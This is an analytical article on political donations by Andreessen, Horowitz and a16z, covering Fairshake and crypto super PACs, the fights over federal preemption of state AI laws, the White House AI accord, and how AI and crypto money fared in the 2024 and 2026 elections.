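The gift had not appeared in federal filings when Bloomberg looked in mid-October. LittleSis' *Black PAC*, which cites the filings by number, lists a single contribution of $2.5 million from Horowitz to BlackPAC on 7 October, three days after the email. BlackPAC, a super PAC that works to turn out Black voters, spent most of its money, $20.8 million, supporting Harris, according to ProPublica's *Blackpac Independent Expenditures*. On the public record, Horowitz gave the same amount to help Harris as to help Trump. The couple may have given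 more through nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors.

Horowitz's friendship with Harris is a plausible motive, but it doesn't explain why the first gifts to the pro-Trump group came, according to Bloomberg, within days of her replacing Biden as the candidate. He may have felt bound by the endorsement he had just made in public. Or he may have wanted to be on good terms with whoever won, which would have been sensible because he had spent the summer complaining that the White House wouldn't see him. The email doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

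### Why the totals differ

Reported donations to Fairshake range from $44 million to $67 million, and some reports give $47 million or $70 million for a slightly larger set of groups. Nearly all of these figures are correct. They differ because they count donations up to different dates, and because some include Fairshake's two affiliates, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress.

| Date | Donor of record | Recipient | Amount |
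|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2023 | AH Capital Management (a16z) | Fairshake | $5 million |
| 13 December 2023 | AH Capital Management | Fairshake | $14 million |
| 2023 | AH Capital Management | Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress | $1.5 million each |
| 30 May 2024 | AH Capital Management | Fairshake | $25 million |
| Summer 2024 | Andreessen | Right for America | $2.5 million |
| Summer 2024 | Horowitz | Right for America | $2.5 million |
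| In the October 2024 filings | Andreessen | Trump's campaign and the Republican Party | $844,600 |
| 7 October 2024 | Horowitz | BlackPAC | $2.5 million |
| After September 2024 | Andreessen | Right for America | $2 million |
| 6 November 2024 | AH Capital Management | Fairshake | $23 million |
| Probably November 2024 | AH Capital Management | Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress | $250,000 each |

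The first three gifts to Fairshake itself total $44 million, the figure Fortune gave in July 2024. The $3 million given to its affiliates, which Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation* dates to 2023, brings the total to the $47 million the firm announced in May.

The firm gave the rest just after the election. On 4 November, the day before the vote, Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported that the firm had promised more than $23 million for the next congressional elections. Coinlive, summarising a New York Times analysis, dates the payment to 6 November. ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings* shows receipts of $23,000,313 for the period ending 25 November, so all but $313 seems to have come from the firm. That raises the firm's donations to Fairshake from $44 million to $67 million. LittleSis also lists $1.75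 million for each affiliate, which brings the total to $70.5 million. Massoglia rounds this to $70 million.

Coinlive also gives a total of about $63 million for the 2024 cycle. This apparently covers all federal donations by the firm and its founders, including those for Trump and Harris, but not the November payment, which the Times counted towards 2026. The pre-election gifts in the table total about $57 million, and smaller gifts to other committees probably make up the difference. LittleSis lists $1 million for the Democrats' main Senate super PAC and $750,000 for the Republicans', though its figures combine several election cycles.

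The fair comparison for the 2024 campaign is between the $47 million given to crypto groups that backed both parties and the $7.8 million given to support Trump, a ratio of about six to one. This excludes money paid on 6 November 2024, the day after the election, because it could not have affected the result. Including that money raises the ratio to nine to one.

None of these groups was set up to fight AI rules. The founders' AI network, Leading the Future, did not launch until August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Their donations in support of Trump were partly about AI, because he had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, but they also favored his positions on tax and crypto. In 2024 the firm opposed AI regulation mainly by lobbying, as it did against SB 1047.

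### How Fairshake works

Fairshake registered in March 2023 and supports candidates it considers friendly to crypto. When a16z crypto announced its first gifts, it said that some policymakers wanted to ban blockchain technology and others wanted no guardrails. It also said the industry needed to show it could be "a force" like the big banks and Big Tech. The firm added that it would not control how Fairshake spent the money.

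A few companies supply nearly all of Fairshake's money. In May 2024 it took in $85 million, of which a16z, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple each gave $25 million and the trading firm Jump Crypto gave $10 million. All other donors combined gave less than $10,000. By October, Coinbase and its staff had given $46.5 million and Ripple $45 million, both slightly more than a16z, so Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* overstates Andreessen's role when it calls Fairshake "Marc Andreessen’s new crypto PAC".

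The fund passes much of its money to its affiliates, and had given them $64 million by October 2024, according to Follow the Crypto. Defend American Jobs spends on Republicans and Protect Progress on Democrats. An advertisement must name the committee that paid for it, so a voter in a Republican primary sees a name that sounds like any other conservative group's. The advertisements seldom mention crypto, since few voters choose a senator on that basis. They focus on whatever might move votes in that state, though the politicians soon learn who paid for them.

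Fairshake's first well-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. She was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in Congress. In early 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements accusing Porter of misleading voters about corporate money in her campaigns. She lost the March primary, but it is hard to credit Fairshake with the result. The top two candidates go on to November in California, and Porter won about 15% of the vote, while Adam Schiff and Steve Garvey won about 32% each. Schiff also had much more money than Porter, and his own advertising helped Garvey by presenting him as the main rival.

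Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more important opponent because he chaired the Senate committee that handles banking and most crypto legislation. By Massoglia's count, the industry spent $40 million to elect his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno. A16z had supplied roughly 27% of the money Fairshake had raised by October. If its share of the $40 million was the same, the firm spent about $11 million to defeat Brown, more than its founders gave to elect Trump.

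Brown lost by less than four percentage points. That much money could have decided such a close race, but Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, and very few senators survive when their party loses the state by that much. It is at least as plausible that the money was decisive in Michigan, where the industry spent $10 million on the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, who won by about 19,000 votes. It spent the same amount on Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who won in Arizona. Even so, Republicans got nearly twice as much of the fund's support as Democrats.

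Fairshake claims that 91% of the candidates it supported in 2024 won, but this overstates its effect because many of them would have won anyway. It supported sitting members of Congress such as Tom Emmer, a Republican leader from a safe district in Minnesota, and more than 90% of House members who seek re-election win. A fund that backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 10 who have an even chance can expect 45 victories, a success rate of 90%, even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. The rate also gives a small sum spent on a safe seat the same weight as $40 million spent in Ohio. Two of the House members Fairshake helped in close races that autumn, the Democrat Yadira Caraveo of Colorado and the Republican Michelle Steel of California, lost.

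Its money probably had the most effect in primaries for open seats, where voters know little about the candidates and a few million dollars can pay for most of the advertising. It spent about $2.5 million supporting Shomari Figures, a Democrat who won both the primary and the seat in an Alabama district.

The success rate also leaves out Fairshake's effect on politicians it never targeted. According to Astral Codex Ten, political committees before 2024 usually worked by giving a member of Congress a few thousand dollars from an industry, and the member took that industry's calls first. Fairshake raised $260 million in the two years to the end of 2024, compared with $87 million for AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and $20 million for the property industry's group. About $100 million of Fairshake's money arrived after the October count, too late to do much in 2024, but it could influence legislators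 without being spent. A legislator deciding how to vote on a crypto bill in 2025 knew what had happened to Porter and Brown, and could see in public filings that Fairshake still had $54 million in the bank three weeks after the election.

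## AI policy and election spending since Trump took office, 2025 to 2026

Trump met Andreessen and Horowitz's clearest AI demand on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, by revoking Biden's executive order on AI. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) notes that developers no longer had to give the government their safety test results.

Several people from a16z also joined the government. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner, took over the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service. Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, the head of policy at a16z crypto, to lead the commodity futures regulator, but withdrew the nomination after other crypto donors opposed him.

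Trump went against the Little Tech Agenda on immigration. In September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Google can pay that far more easily than a company with ten engineers, so the fee favours large companies, as Andreessen and Horowitz say regulation does.

### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, most of the AI rules that a16z disliked were state rules. A startup sells across the country almost from its first day, and a16z argues that each new state law may force it to take engineers off the product. In a16z's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Matt Perault of the firm's policy staff counts roughly 1,500 state AI bills in the 2026 sessions. He counts more than 1,000 for 2025, of which about 200 became law. His colleague Collin McCune concedes that some of these laws hardly affect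 startups.

The firm wanted federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. McCune says on the podcast that the moratorium "almost got done", and he has a point despite the lopsided vote. Republican senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the night before, and its supporters voted with everyone else once the deal collapsed. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

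Much of the resistance to curbing state AI laws came from Trump's own party. The Daily Upside reported that a Republican legislator from South Carolina wrote a letter opposing the curbs, which nearly 300 state lawmakers signed, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state had a right to pass its own AI laws.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order might discourage legislatures from passing new laws, but companies still had to obey existing ones. The administration then published a short framework for Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft bill that would override state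 laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### What a16z would put in a federal law

a16z published its own proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, late in 2025. It would have Congress govern how companies develop models and leave states to police harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. It would also require parental controls for users aged 13 to 17 and give startups and researchers access to publicly funded computing power and data.

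The firm asks little of developers themselves. The developer of a base model, the general model on which others build products, would have to disclose five sets of facts:

- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- what it is for, and what kinds of input and output it handles
- which languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

Developers of "less powerful models" would not have to disclose even this. The firm calls the list "AI Model Facts" and compares it to a nutrition label. It had been promoting the idea since April 2025, when Axios (2025) reported its view that broader transparency mandates were unconstitutional and uniquely harmful to startups. a16z's *AI Model Facts* gives examples of what those broader mandates would cover, including impact assessments, red-team results and details of training data.

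Most developers already publish nearly everything on the list, so the law would require almost nothing new of them. The public would also learn almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous. The firm wants Congress to "take the lead" on development, but its proposal would require only these five disclosures from developers before they release a model. Since states could not regulate development, the largest developers would have fewer obligations than under the state laws.

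McCune and Perault defend this by arguing that safety frameworks favour the companies with the most lawyers. They say they would strongly oppose a federal version of SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold hardly any startup meets. The firm called the thresholds in SB 1047 arbitrary, but its own exemption for less powerful models would also need a threshold, and it doesn't say where it would set one.

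On catastrophic risk, the firm has moved some way from Andreessen's 2023 essay. It suggests that a federal office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control", a fear Andreessen had dismissed as a category error. The firm is wrong, however, to argue that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it helps both attackers and defenders. Both may gain, but not equally or at the same time. A hospital that takes six months to fix a software flaw is worse off if attackers can now find it in a day.

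Perault also uses the word "licensing" very broadly. He reasonably applies it to any rule that a model must reach a certain score on a government test before release. He then extends it to voluntary schemes that give companies some protection from lawsuits if they pass an outside check, though he admits that this is "probably not exactly the right term". He is right that such a scheme could hurt a startup that can't afford the check, but the startup could still release its model without asking permission, which it couldn't do if it needed a licence.

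### From hands-off to thirty days' notice

By the middle of 2026, the Trump administration was asking for more than Biden's order had required. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an early June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Later that month, the administration cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

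Biden's order had required companies to report on their models, but not to wait. Approval of individual customers is closer to a licence than anything in that order, even if OpenAI could in theory have refused. Techdirt took these interventions as further evidence that the founders had backed Trump for access and power rather than to protect AI. The reversal is embarrassing for them, but it is weak evidence of their motives in July 2024, because nobody then knew that Trump would do this, and for well over a year he had mostly done what they wanted.

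On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary, 308-word accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the name refers to AI in general, not only to systems smarter than people. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

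Under the accord, the companies should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. ABC News reported that as of 10 October the administration had not explained in detail how this would work.

David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". A company that breaks the accord would not be fined, but it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

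In one way the accord resembles what Andreessen warned about in 2023, since the heads of very large companies agreed on safety rules with the government and no startup signed. But it doesn't keep startups out of the market, because they can release models without hiring an auditor. It would start to keep them out if Congress or the big companies' customers demanded the same audits from everyone.

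### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

While the firm lobbied for preemption, its founders funded a super PAC to elect candidates who would vote for it. The super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group favors light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. If the group's filings follow the same practice as Fairshake's, some of the founders' $50 million may be the firm's money. Either way, the total is more than six times what the two men gave to help elect Trump.

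Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the new network copied Fairshake's method. Like Fairshake, it has a separate arm for each party.

This time the other side had money too. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition matters less if the nonprofit has other donors, because Anthropic's gift can pay for lobbying and free the other donors' money for campaigns.

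The two networks spent on opposite sides of the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law requiring the biggest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a figure of $19 million, which covers all the groups that backed Bores on safety grounds.

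Leading the Future kept Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress. He came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, he told both AI companies from the podium that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future may not have been what kept Bores out. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favourite and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Public First can't claim much influence either, since its side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and lost.

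Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to believe it will oppose anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to believe it will help those who do. A state legislator who watched the Bores race could reasonably draw either conclusion, and might also notice that promising to regulate AI did not hurt Lasher.

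### The general election

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, much of it on safe seats.

The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat the state had elected to the Senate since 1998. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. AI money may have hurt Graham, but Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins that night, and a national swing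 of that size could have beaten her anyway.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its success, because most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. AI probably didn't decide many votes for Congress. In a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cited in June, AI had risen in importance to voters faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

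### Fairshake's 92%

Fairshake, to which a16z had given $23 million for the 2026 elections the day after the 2024 vote, spent far more than either AI network. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. The writer Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, disputes what that number means. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) groups the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the likely or clear favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (Her totals, 84 wins in 92 races, differ slightly from Fairshake's.) Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting candidates who lost.

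As in 2024, a fund whose advertisements had no effect on the results would have done about as well as Fairshake. If it had even odds in each competitive race, it could expect 83 wins out of 92, one fewer than White counts for Fairshake.

The industry's most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom Fairshake had boasted of removing from the Senate in 2024, ran in the special election for J.D. Vance's old seat. The industry spent $64 million to stop him, up from $40 million in 2024, but he beat the Republican Jon Husted. The industry opposed Brown in both elections, but each result followed the national vote. He lost narrowly in 2024, when Trump won Ohio easily, and won in a very good year for Democrats.

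Fortune (2026) reports that Fairshake also spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and millions more on her main rivals. Stratton won the nomination and then the seat. Fairshake did better in primaries overall. By White's count, crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, about 64% of which went to winners. Fairshake's only success in a competitive general election race was in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent trying to unseat Senator Pete Ricketts.

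White's measure, the share of money spent on losers, is better than a simple win rate because it gives Ohio more weight than a safe House seat. But it doesn't show what the money changed either. A fund that wants to affect results should spend most where its candidates might lose, so a large share of its money will go to losers even if its advertisements work. Husted might have lost by more without the $64 million. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar races with and without the spending, which is hard because Fairshake doesn't choose its races at random.

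White argues that these groups get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the fear should now fade. It probably will to some extent, since senators can now cite Brown's example. But Brown faced $64 million of hostile spending, and a politician with no strong views on crypto or AI may still prefer to avoid that. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.
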